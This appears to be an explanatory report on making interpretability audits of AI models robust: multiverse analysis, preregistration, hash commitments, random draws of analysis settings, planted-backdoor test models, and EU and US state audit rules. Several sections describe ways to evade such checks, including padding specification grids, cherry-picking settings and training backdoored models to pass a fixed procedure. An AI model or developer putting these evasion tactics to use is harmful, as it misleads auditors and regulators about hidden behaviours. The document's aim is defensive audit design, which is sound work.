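Reporting the results of every reasonable specification is called multiverse analysis. Psychologists introduced the method under that name in 2016, using a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days to count as fertile and whom to count as single. The published analysis had found a statistically significant result in the first of two datasets, but only 7 of the 120 combinations of choices gave one. In the second dataset, 88 of 210 combinations did, and a table of all the results showed that they depended a lot on how the analyst classified relationships.

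Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a procedure that an interpretability team could follow:

1. Choose the result to track, such as the rank of a target word.
2. List every decision and its defensible options.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense together.
4. Decide whether the remaining specifications answer the same question.
5. Register the plan.
6. Run everything and report the whole distribution.

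Analysts often show the distribution as a specification curve. They plot the results from lowest to highest, with marks under each point for the options that produced it. If all the clean results came from one lens, the marks for that lens would bunch at one end.

The fourth step matters because two defensible options may not be interchangeable. In interpretability, an analyst can defensibly search either the matrices that write to the residual stream or those that read from it. But if a backdoor is only in the matrices that read from it, a multiverse analysis that pools the two searches could make most of the evidence seem clean.

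A developer could exploit this by padding the grid. Suppose one lens detects a target word in 6 of 24 layers, or 25 percent of the specifications. Adding two lenses that never detect it lowers the share to 6 of 72, or 8 percent. Short and colleagues warn against treating the most common result as the one most likely to be correct. For a claim that a behaviour is absent, the six detections are the most important part of the report, provided they are better than chance.

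They also recommend measuring and reporting how much the specifications overlap, because overlap can make a result look more robust than it is. If a grid is too large to run in full, the analyst can sample from it. They argue that a multiverse analysis still needs advance registration, because an analyst who has seen the results can leave out the options that gave unwelcome ones.

### Preregistration and commitments

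*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a preregistration template for behavioural experiments on language models. Vaccaro simulated a test of anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence that the effect is general.

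Researchers who fill in the template give the exact version of the model, including a hash of the weights if they are public, and any quantization. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. An equivalent form for a decomposition would list the layers, ranks, lenses and reference texts that the analysts had already looked at.

Preregistration is weaker in an audit than in a clinical trial. Doctors register a trial before the patients' outcomes exist, but a developer already has the weights and can run the entire grid in private before registering the most favourable specification. Vaccaro argues that specification search is most tempting where runs take little compute and there are many defensible options. Decompositions meet both conditions, though the small amount of compute also lets an auditor run the full grid.

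Hash commitments let an auditor check part of the process. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. If the developer publishes the hash of the weights and hands over the weights later, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that the weights haven't changed. The developer can commit to a file of settings in the same way, with two precautions. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise anyone could hash all 1,920 specifications and find the match. The developer should also make only one commitment per audit, since a developer who secretly committed to every specification could later reveal only the one with the best result.

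A commitment shows when the developer fixed something, not how the developer chose it. To prevent the developer from choosing settings by their results, the auditor should draw them after the developer has committed to the weights:

1. Both sides agree on the list of defensible specifications.
2. The developer publishes the hash of the weights.
3. A public source of randomness, such as a later lottery draw, selects specifications from the list.
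4. The auditor runs all of them and reports every result.

The public draw also prevents the auditor from cherry-picking. Suppose the developer reports a clean result, but only 10 percent of the agreed specifications give one. Three specifications drawn at random would then all give clean results in about one in a thousand audits. Overlap between specifications does not affect this figure, because the model's weights are fixed and the auditor samples from a fixed list.

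### Tests with known answers

Even an honest draw is uninformative if nothing on the list can detect the behaviour. The auditor can test detection on models with planted behaviours, often called model organisms, and measure false alarms on harmless control models. Whoever reads the token lists should not know which model is which.

A handful of models with planted behaviours is too few to show that a method rarely misses them. The J++-lens succeeded on all six backdoors in the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, but a method that misses 39 percent of such backdoors would still find six out of six about 5 percent of the time. An auditor would need to see the method find 59 out of 59 to rule out a miss rate above 5 percent with the same confidence. The planted behaviours would also have to resemble the ones the auditor is worried about, which is difficult to establish for behaviours nobody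 has seen yet.

### A fixed procedure as a target

A serious objection to all of these safeguards is that developers can train their models to pass a fixed procedure if regulators publish one, and can cherry-pick if the procedure stays flexible. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoors that left few traces on ordinary text, which showed that training towards a known test can work. Developers could also do this without intending to deceive, by keeping whichever training changes happened to improve their score on the published procedure.

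An auditor can make it harder for a developer to hide a behaviour by drawing the settings at random from a list of specifications, though this is only a partial solution. The procedure for the draw is public and fixed, but while training the model the developer does not know which settings will be drawn, so it has to hide the behaviour under most of the specifications. If it succeeds for half of them, ten draws will all miss the behaviour about once in a thousand audits. If it succeeds for 90 percent, ten draws will all miss it 35 percent of the time, and 30 draws will all miss it 4 percent of the time.

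The draw therefore helps most when the specifications are varied enough that no single countermeasure defeats nearly all of them. Five collections of ordinary web text would add little variety, but a list that covers weights, activations and outputs, and also lets the auditor supply unusual reference text, would add much more.

Drawing new settings for each audit makes results harder to compare. If one company's model is tested with a sensitive lens and another's with an insensitive one, the difference between their results may have nothing to do with the models. A regulator could reduce this problem by waiting until several developers have committed to their weights, then using the same settings for all of them. To compare models across years, the auditor also has to apply next year's settings to this year's model. This is easy with a deterministic method if someone has kept the old weights,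 because the auditor can test both models without retraining anything. The auditor could also use a few fixed settings every year to keep a continuous record, although developers would learn to do well on those settings.

### What the rules require

In Europe, the main text is the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples of suitable evaluation methods, including benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms, but not interpretability. The list is not exhaustive, so a company may submit a decomposition, but the evaluation rules do not require one or set conditions for its settings.

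Some of the general provisions would still help. Evaluations must be reproducible, and companies must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding a systemic risk and describe how they conducted and scored the evaluations. If a company used a decomposition to assess such a risk, this requirement, read strictly, would cover the specifications it dropped, but the company could argue that these were only part of developing the method. The code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office asks. An equivalent rule for decompositions would require readouts for randomly chosen directions as well as for the directions the company found interesting.

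Under the code, evaluation teams should receive access to activations, gradients and logits where appropriate, and 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators should receive adequate access on the same terms. A company does not need external evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code does not specifically guarantee evaluators a copy of the weights or input into the developer's analysis settings.

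In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state with a law on frontier AI safety, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

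The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's full text shortly before it passed, describes an audit of whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, not an audit of the model. The audit provisions don't mention interpretability or analysis settings. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who could not take notes would struggle to compare hundreds of specifications.

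The law could still support the kind of check that Hinns and colleagues recommend. If a developer wrote a specification into its safety framework, the auditor would have to check whether the developer had followed it, and the developer would have to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. This would work somewhat like preregistration, but only for developers who volunteered a specification.

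The amendment also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A cherry-picked table might count as misleading even if every number in it is correct. However, the amendment exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would probably protect an analyst who selected results without realizing it.

The state may see less than the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must keep a copy of the unredacted audit report, but no state body has an explicit right to it. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the company's own report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

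California and New York do not require such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the usual obligations under laws like theirs as transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. The list does not include interpretability evidence. In September 2026, California created a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These measures may determine who carries out audits there, but they do not settle which specifications auditors should ask for.

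### What access auditors get

Auditors' access is still under negotiation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in development. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would see roughly as much as its internal risk staff do and would be free to publish what they found. An auditor checking a decomposition might then get access to the weights and to the people who ran the analysis. But this is still a proposal, and Krywko found no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

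Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Such access is useful for detecting selective reporting, because the analysts may remember which specifications they abandoned, and an auditor can compare their accounts with the computing logs. But auditors who work beside the analysts every day may become reluctant to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

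Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical. Analysis settings could easily be classed as proprietary. A company could then publish an auditor's finding in full but redact the layer, reference text and list of deleted words, so outside readers could not rerun the analysis.
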